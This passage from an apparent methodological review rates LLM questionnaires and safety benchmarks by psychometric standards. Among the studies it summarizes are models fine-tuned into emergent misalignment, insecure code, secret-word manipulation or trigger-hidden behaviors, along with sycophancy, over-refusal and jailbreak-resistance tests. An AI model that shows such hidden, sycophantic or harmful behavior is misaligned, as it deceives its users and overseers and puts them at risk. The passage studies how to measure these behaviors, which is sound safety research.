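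Angst also called the number and content of COSMIN's hypotheses arbitrary, because the list of possible ones is almost endless. Angst further objected that change rarely has a gold standard, since each patient experiences pain, for example, differently. The COSMIN authors agree that there is no gold standard for pain. A study of hip patients, *Measurement properties of the OARSI core set of performance-based measures*, illustrates the difficulty. Experts predicted that change on a walking test would correlate at 0.4 or more with an anchor question about change. The correlation was 0.28, and either the test or the anchor could be at fault.

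With language models, researchers can produce the change themselves. To test a risk-seeking scale, they could train copies of one model on sets of decisions in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the choices are risky, with no text about the model's character. They would then give the copies new decisions in a different format to measure how much their behavior had changed. Last, they would give the copies the questionnaire in fresh conversations, using several wordings. Scores should rise as the copies' behavior becomes riskier. The score of a copy trained on unrelated material should shift by less than the smallest detectable change, and the risk-trained copies should keep their old scores on scales for unrelated traits. Training the copies back toward their original behavior would show whether their scores also return.

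Researchers still need the behavioral check, because the mix of the training data does not determine how much the model changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three open base models on answers to American opinion surveys. They mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favored the larger group by more than the mix did. On new questions, their answers shifted in the same direction but less, and changed little more once one group's share passed 70%. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores on the reworded questions stayed close to the mix.

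The same training mix therefore produced different amounts of change, depending on the questions and on how the models answered them. The study measured only survey answers, so it cannot show which amount matches the models' behavior elsewhere. The amount of change also depended on the training method. A second round of imitating example answers brought one-sided models back to the middle when the new data were balanced, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left them close to where they had started. A developer who saw an unchanged score after training on pairs might blame the questionnaire when the model had barely changed.

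### Before and after post-training

Most before-and-after studies compare a base model with the version that its developer trained to follow instructions. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave six such pairs a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. The instruction-tuned versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied 40% less between runs on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. However, the researchers gave behavioral tasks only to instruction-tuned models, so the comparison cannot show whether the base models behaved less agreeably.

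Song and colleagues compared the change in questionnaire scores with the change in the probabilities that models assign to realistic responses, a measure closer to behavior. Across four pairs of models, instruction tuning raised questionnaire scores for prosocial values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. The corresponding response probabilities rose in seven of the 12 and fell in five.

The results on the rewritten items suggest why. On the original values questionnaire, the share of score variation explained by the intended value rose from 42% to 61% after instruction tuning. On the rewritten version, which made the value harder to recognize, it stayed at about 45%. Instruction tuning seems to have changed how models respond to obvious values items. A developer could easily mistake this change in how the questionnaire works for a change in values. The evidence is thin because there were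 only four pairs of models, but all four moved in the same direction.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. They split the Pinocchio dimension from their earlier work into two 24-item scales, one about warmth, absorption and meaning, and one about distress, loss of control and other claims that developers tend to discourage. The warmth score rose in 62 of 67 pairs of base and post-trained models, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, though some pairs changed by about 0.4 in each direction.

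Agreement bias could account for some of the rise in warmth. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so two-thirds of any bias enters the score, and a rise of 0.30 in the tendency to agree would produce the whole 0.20 increase. That bias should also have raised the distress score, unless post-training made models deny distress, which is possible because some developers seem to train for this. The base models had to pick a number from the scale, while the post-trained ones answered as they would in a chat, so the difference in scores also includes any effect of format. The researchers found equal loadings for the warmth scale in both groups, but comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

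The study has better evidence that scores stay stable when they should. Forty-one models answered the same items again after eight months, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. A correlation would miss a shift that all the models shared, but it rules out large random changes.

Researchers could also follow a score through training, using two measures from *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of the stances that models take in their responses. The magnitude of a drift is the change in a stance's probability between two checkpoints, and its timing is the fraction of training needed for that probability to come close to its eventual peak or low. If a questionnaire is responsive, its scores should move at about the same point in training as the behavior.

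### Playing a role

Prompts can change scores without any training. Serapio-García and colleagues raised and lowered scores on chosen traits by describing those traits in the prompt. Such a change shows that the model followed an instruction, and it should end when the instruction is removed, whereas a changed disposition would remain.

Han and colleagues tested whether the instruction also changes behavior. They told 12 instruction-tuned models to be agreeable, or to be good at self-regulation, using three styles of prompt. They then used the models' scores to predict whether a persona had been present. The regression coefficient for agreeableness was 3.95 in one case, so each additional standard deviation of agreeableness multiplied the odds of a persona by $e^{3.95} \approx 52$. The coefficient for sycophancy, measured by changed answers to moral dilemmas, was 0.03, so the odds hardly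 changed.

| Persona | Coefficient for self-report | Coefficient for behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulating | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

So the personas changed the questionnaire scores but mostly not the task results. The personas may have changed only how the models described themselves, in which case the scores wrongly indicated a change in the traits. Or the tasks may have been poor tests of these traits, since an agreeable person need not abandon a moral judgment. Directly instructing the models to give in to other people's opinions would have shown whether the sycophancy task could detect a change.

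Song and colleagues found that demographic personas also exaggerate differences between groups. Telling a model to be old or left-wing moved its questionnaire answers more than three times as far as the corresponding groups of people differ, relative to the spread of scores in a value profile. By the COSMIN standard, that would count against the questionnaire, even though the answers usually moved in the right direction.

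Kocielnik and colleagues found that answers and behavior can also agree merely because the answers are still in the prompt. A developer who wants to know what training did should therefore remove every persona, start a new conversation and measure again.

### Models that describe what they have learned

The most encouraging evidence comes from a design that Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on a behavior, such as choosing gambles over guaranteed payments, without training them to describe it. The models could still describe the behavior when asked.

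In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the settings with open models. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the training.

| Trained behavior | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Making risky economic choices | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% |
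| Getting someone to say a secret word | 56% and 66% for two words |

These results came from training a tiny add-on to one layer of each model. The effect was also specific, since a steering vector taken from the training on risky choices produced matching answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time. The study has no score from before the training, so its percentages are not change scores. Its questions also mostly measure which way a model leans, but a developer usually wants to know how far it leans.

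*Self-Interpretability* (2025) measures how closely models' self-reports follow a trained change. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they were choosing between. The weights the models later reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those that actually guided their decisions. Reports from the original models correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge does not explain the result. The weights that guided the decisions are a fair gold standard for such a narrow claim, but both correlations fall short of the 0.70 that COSMIN requires between a measure and a gold standard.

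A model's self-descriptions do not always change when its behavior does. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that they weaken when a trained behavior appears only after a trigger in the prompt, the case in which a developer would most want a warning. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), fine-tuning with small add-ons changed models' behavior at every size tested, but the models' explanations matched the new behavior better than the old only when the add-ons were large enough.

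### Misaligned and back again

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, came closest to the full design. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful well beyond the training topic. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

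Across the 15 versions, harmfulness and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. That correlation compares levels, but responsiveness in COSMIN concerns changes, which agree less well here. On a scale from 0 to 1, realigning the trivia models cut self-rated harm from 0.62 to 0.14 but harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two smaller models account for most of the gap. Their harmfulness averaged about 0.67 before realignment and 0.56 after it, while their self-rated harm after realignment can have averaged no more than 0.21. Anyone relying on the self-ratings would have concluded that realignment had almost fully corrected these models.

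The scoring may exaggerate this gap, because harmfulness counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. A model that is usually harmless could rate itself accurately and still receive a bad harmfulness score. The trivia models' self-ratings are also hard to interpret, because a model trained to answer questions incorrectly may rate itself as unhelpful because that is the wrong answer. The code models did not have this training, and their self-ratings still rose and fell with their average harmfulness, though by less.

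Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The misaligned trivia models moved away from the original models' moral profile, as one would expect. The misaligned code models moved further towards it, even though they too had become more harmful, and realignment moved them back. This established questionnaire was therefore less responsive than blunt questions about good and evil.

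Clinical scales have had better results, with some help from the design. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 1,000 everyday scenarios to pick the number of a depressed or paranoid reaction. They then measured how much probability the models gave to symptomatic answers on a depression scale and a paranoia scale. These are the results for Qwen 2.5:

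| Choices in training | Depression scale | Paranoia scale |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Negative in general | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Each scale responded mainly to its own disorder, but the depression scale hardly distinguished depression from general negativity. The training reactions also resemble the scale items. For example, one reaction to a party invitation is to decline because "I'll just bring everyone down anyway", which is close to an item about worthlessness. The comparison model was trained to make healthy choices, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.88 combines two changes in opposite directions.

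### Counting the hypotheses

None of these studies set out hypotheses for a COSMIN review, so the table applies the 75% criterion of Mokkink and colleagues to hypotheses written retrospectively. The four hypotheses for each clinical scale are that training on the disorder it measures should raise the score, training on the other disorder should raise it much less, training on general negativity should raise it clearly less, and training on random choices should leave it unchanged.

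| Change and instrument | Results that agree | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, trait scales (Han and colleagues) | Behavior follows the score in apparently 1 of 6 comparisons | Insufficient |
| Instruction tuning, prosocial scales (Song and colleagues) | Both measures move together in 6 to 8 of 12 | Neither |
| Post-training, warmth scale (Plisiecki and colleagues) | No behavior measured | Indeterminate |
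| Misalignment and realignment, self-ratings (Vaugrante and colleagues) | About 11 of 12 steps, counting direction only | Sufficient |
| The same, Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 2 of 4 average shifts | Neither |
| Fine-tuning, depression scale (Milano and Marocco) | 2 of 4 | Neither |
| Fine-tuning, paranoia scale (Milano and Marocco) | 3 of 4 | Sufficient |

Angst's complaint about arbitrary hypotheses applies to both "sufficient" ratings. The self-ratings would do worse if they also had to change by the right amount, and the paranoia scale would fall below 75% if one more hypothesis failed. Certainty in both ratings is very low in any case, because one is based on versions of three related models and the other on copies of a single model.

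## Surveys of published practice: which properties go untested

The studies discussed so far were designed to test questionnaires, so they provide little evidence of how often other researchers test theirs. Several surveys have examined this, mostly for benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and less often for questionnaires. None appears to code studies for all nine COSMIN properties.

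### What reviewers have counted

The survey closest to the subject is *Large Language Model Psychometrics*. It describes the evidence on reliability and validity but does not count how many studies tested each property. On content validity, it concludes that researchers rarely evaluate items they wrote themselves or had a model write, although these items have no earlier research behind them. On reliability, like the studies above, it reports high alphas alongside scores that change with the prompt. It also cites Löhn and colleagues, who set out requirements for a valid test, checked 25 studies against them, and found that researchers often overlooked them.

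Actual counts are available only for benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts coded how each paper defined the phenomenon it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers. Their average kappa was 0.52, below COSMIN's threshold of 0.70, so the survey's percentages are approximate.

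In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks for the risks they cover, how they quantify those risks and how they connect scores to the real world. Yu and colleagues also describe their counts as indicative. The table matches figures from both surveys to the nearest COSMIN property.

| COSMIN property | Closest practice that reviewers counted | Share of benchmarks |
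|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Defining what the benchmark measures (Bean and colleagues) | 78% |
| Content validity | Basing the definition or measure on an established framework or standard (Yu and colleagues) | 38% |
| Content validity | Stating which risks the benchmark leaves out (Yu and colleagues) | 34% |
| Construct validity | Comparing results with benchmarks for similar phenomena (Bean and colleagues) | 35% |
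| Construct or criterion validity | Comparing results with a more realistic setting (Bean and colleagues) | 31% |
| Reliability and measurement error | Using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models (Bean and colleagues) | 16% |
| Structural validity, internal consistency, measurement invariance, responsiveness | No figure in either survey | |

These practices are much easier to satisfy than COSMIN's criteria. A paper can define "harmlessness" in a sentence and still use irrelevant items. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of construct validity in 53% of the papers, but they included papers that only suggested their design captured what users want, whereas COSMIN would require hypotheses and data.

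The 16% figure is the most worrying because it means that about five out of six papers compare models without checking whether the differences between them are larger than chance would produce. Safety researchers know about the problem. Yu and colleagues found an acknowledgment of uncertainty in 94% of safety benchmarks, typically in a disclaimer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern in alignment papers, which discuss their limitations in prose but rarely report uncertainty in a structured form.

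Some gaps are more defensible. Of the 445 benchmarks, 61% define the phenomenon they measure as a composite of several abilities. Where these composites are formative, structural validity and internal consistency don't apply, but the list of parts has to be complete. The 210 safety benchmarks do poorly on completeness. Of these, 170 test only risks that their designers had specified in advance, and 143 use isolated exchanges with a single user message, so a model that behaves well on the first turn but gives in on the tenth would pass them.

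The scores also lose information. Pass/fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 of the safety benchmarks, so a rude reply may count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Scores with similar names can also measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists three with some form of "safety score". One requires that the model leak nothing, another averages aspects of personalized safety with equal weights, and the third is a weighted score for medical safety.

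### Safety scores that follow capability

A test can also fail by measuring a different construct from the one in its name. Psychologists check for this by comparing the test with tests of other constructs. They call the property discriminant validity, and COSMIN includes it in construct validity. For AI safety tests, the obvious other construct to compare against is general capability, because a model that knows more and reasons better will do well on many tests whatever its values.

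Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made this comparison for a wide range of safety benchmarks. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a standardized table $B$ and extracted its first principal component $v_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. It accounted for 71% of the variance. Each model's capability score is its row of the table multiplied by these weights, and the test is how well the ranking by capability matches the ranking by safety score $s$:

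$$c = B\,v_1 \qquad \rho = \text{rank correlation}(c, s)$$

Higher values of *s* always mean safer behavior.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answer questions about social groups when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
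| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability more closely than capability benchmarks typically followed one another. A developer could train a larger model, watch both scores rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

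The scoring rule alone can make a measure of calibration correlate strongly with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. On the same set of knowledge questions, one measure of calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.20 and another, the Brier score, at 0.96. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term, which depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When researchers compare models of different ability, the second term has the larger effect on the score.

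However, a high correlation with capability does not prove that a test fails. A model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, in which case truthfulness and capability would rise together even on a perfect test. Ren and colleagues also treat all correlations below 0.40 as low, including negative ones, although how well a test separates two constructs depends on the strength of the correlation regardless of its sign. The sycophancy and capability rankings correlate at −0.67, so they share about 45% of their variance. More capable models may really have been more sycophantic, or failing the test may have required some skill.

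In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and kept 48 after removing those where models hardly differed or formatting distorted the answers. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks did, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capabilities, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" were hard to tell apart. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero.

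Shared methods explained more of the agreement between benchmarks than shared concepts did. Once the researchers accounted for whether a language model had graded the answers, benchmarks for the same concept agreed no more than benchmarks for different concepts. Over-refusal benchmarks, which are meant to catch models that reject harmless requests, gave more encouraging results. As the designers intended, models that scored well on them tended to score badly on refusal benchmarks, and vice versa.

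According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ, scored by accuracy, is often the only bias benchmark in the documents that developers have recently published with commercial models. One of its questions mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ren and colleagues had already criticized Google DeepMind for presenting scores on BBQ's clear questions as a safety result. If a developer reports only BBQ accuracy, a new model that improved only in reasoning could appear less biased.

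Part of the similarity between BBQ and the reasoning benchmarks may come from general ability, which Desai and colleagues did not adjust for before comparing concepts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) did adjust for knowledge, using up to 22 models and four benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). After the adjustment, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides knowledge.

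Another of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches everything, and if a share π of the records is unsafe, it scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Labeling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable answers. The response-set problem therefore also affects a test with no questions about the model itself. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 96% of the harmless records unsafe, yet it had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks.

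Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a false trade-off between resisting harmful tasks and recognizing harmless records. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Several of the questionnaire studies in earlier sections compared fewer than seven models.

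### Sixteen instruments and nine properties

The next table collects COSMIN ratings for 16 instruments from the preceding sections. The ratings follow the criteria of Mokkink and colleagues, with some additions for cases those criteria do not settle.

- **+** (sufficient): the result meets COSMIN's threshold.
- **−** (insufficient): the result includes the necessary information and misses the threshold.
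- **?** (indeterminate): researchers collected relevant evidence, but a statistic or threshold is missing, or studies or subscales disagree. This mark also covers cases in which more than 25% but fewer than 75% of the hypotheses hold, for which COSMIN has no rating.
- **Empty** (not tested): none of the studies in the preceding sections tested the property.

Each row pools different versions of an instrument. COSMIN forbids this, but separate rows would make almost every version look untested.

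| Instrument and respondents | Content | Structural | Internal consistency | Invariance | Reliability | Measurement error | Criterion | Construct | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values questionnaires, default models | − | ? | ? | | ? | | | ? | ? |
| Big Five inventories, default models | − | − | ? | ? | − | ? | | − | ? |
| Big Five items adapted to models, default models | + | − | ? | | | ? | | | |
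| Big Five inventories, personas | | − | ? | ? | ? | | | ? | − |
| Big Five statements in matched pairs, personas | | | | | | | | + | |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, default and fine-tuned models | | | | | ? | | | ? | ? |
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, default models | | | | | ? | | | + | |
| Contreras's inventory for models, default models | | − | ? | | ? | | | ? | |
| Model-written power-seeking questions, default models | − | | | | | | | | |
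| Planned-behavior questions, default models | | | | | | | | ? | |
| Scale of anxiety about AI, simulated British adults | | ? | | + | | | | | |
| Warmth scale of Plisiecki and colleagues, default models | | ? | | ? | + | | | | ? |
| Self-ratings of good and evil, fine-tuned models | | | | | | | | + | + |
| Depression scale, fine-tuned models | | | | | | | | | ? |
| Paranoia scale, fine-tuned models | | | | | | | | | + |
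| Self-reported decision weights, fine-tuned models | | | | | | | − | | ? |

Of the 144 cells, 96 are empty, 29 are indeterminate, 11 are insufficient and 8 are sufficient. No instrument has more than two sufficient ratings. None has a sufficient rating for structural validity, internal consistency, measurement error or criterion validity. Four of the subscales in Schwartz's questionnaire met the standard for structural validity, but others failed, so the questionnaire as a whole is rated indeterminate.

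Several of the eight passes are fragile. The sexism inventory in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* passes only on its relationship to other questionnaires, and both passes for the self-ratings of good and evil depend on three related models. Nobody varied the prompt when retesting the warmth scale.

The power-seeking questions have eight empty cells. They concern AI safety more directly than anything else in the table. Researchers have used them widely, but mostly as a ready-made measure. Studies not covered here may fill some of these cells.

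Reviewers could also assign some of the marks differently. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited their own tests of benchmark validity and showed that implementation details invisible in the reported numbers can produce the conclusions. When they applied a six-point check to two models and five benchmarks, none of their results counted as confirmed. Their case study is small, but the ratings above also depend on choices, such as which hypotheses to count and which versions to pool, though the number of empty cells depends on them less.

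### Why the cells stay empty

Criterion validity is the most neglected property, with 15 of 16 cells empty. This is largely justified because most values have no gold standard, though the self-reported decision weights are the exception.

Measurement error comes next, with 14 empty cells. Researchers have little incentive to study it while the lack of a minimal important change keeps every rating indeterminate. Yu and colleagues suggest a calculation that could help to set such thresholds. They multiply the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are in real use:

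$$\text{exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries concerned self-harm and about 593 in 10,000 were sexual. If the refusal rate fell by one percentage point in each category, a chatbot would answer about 5 more self-harm queries and 593 more sexual queries per million queries overall. The same change in score therefore produces over 100 times as many extra answers about sexual content, although a bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage. A developer could set a threshold for the score by deciding how many extra answers of each kind are tolerable, but nobody can yet do this for a values questionnaire.

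Measurement invariance has 12 empty cells, internal consistency 11 and structural validity 9. All three require many respondents, and researchers have not agreed on who the respondents should be. Benchmark developers can avoid the question because, as *Large Language Model Psychometrics* points out, they can score a single model and report its average.

Large samples also cost money. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect answers from 53 models, even though they left out every benchmark with more than one turn and took at most 1,000 items from each of the others. Tests in which agents work for hours would cost much more per model. The researchers released all their answers and scores, so the developer of a new benchmark can cheaply compare results by running it on some of the same models.

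Habit is a more likely reason than cost for the 12 empty cells for content validity, because a small panel can review items without access to a model. Benchmark developers usually try to cover a construct by collecting a very large number of items, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* notes that this makes it impractical to check the quality of each one. Drawing items at random from a defined set of tasks would avoid this problem, but only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did so for any of their items. A panel would have trouble judging whether the other benchmarks are complete, because it is often unclear what their items are a sample of.

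Health research has a poor record on content validity too. Only about 15 diabetes-specific questionnaires, or 27%, had adequate content, and Mokkink and colleagues cite similar results from other fields of medicine. But health researchers have been working on the problem for much longer. COSMIN's database contains more than 100 new reviews of questionnaires for each year after 2015, up from fewer than ten a year before 2000. A researcher planning a diabetes trial can look up the 15 or so questionnaires that passed, while developers choosing a values questionnaire for a language model have no such list.
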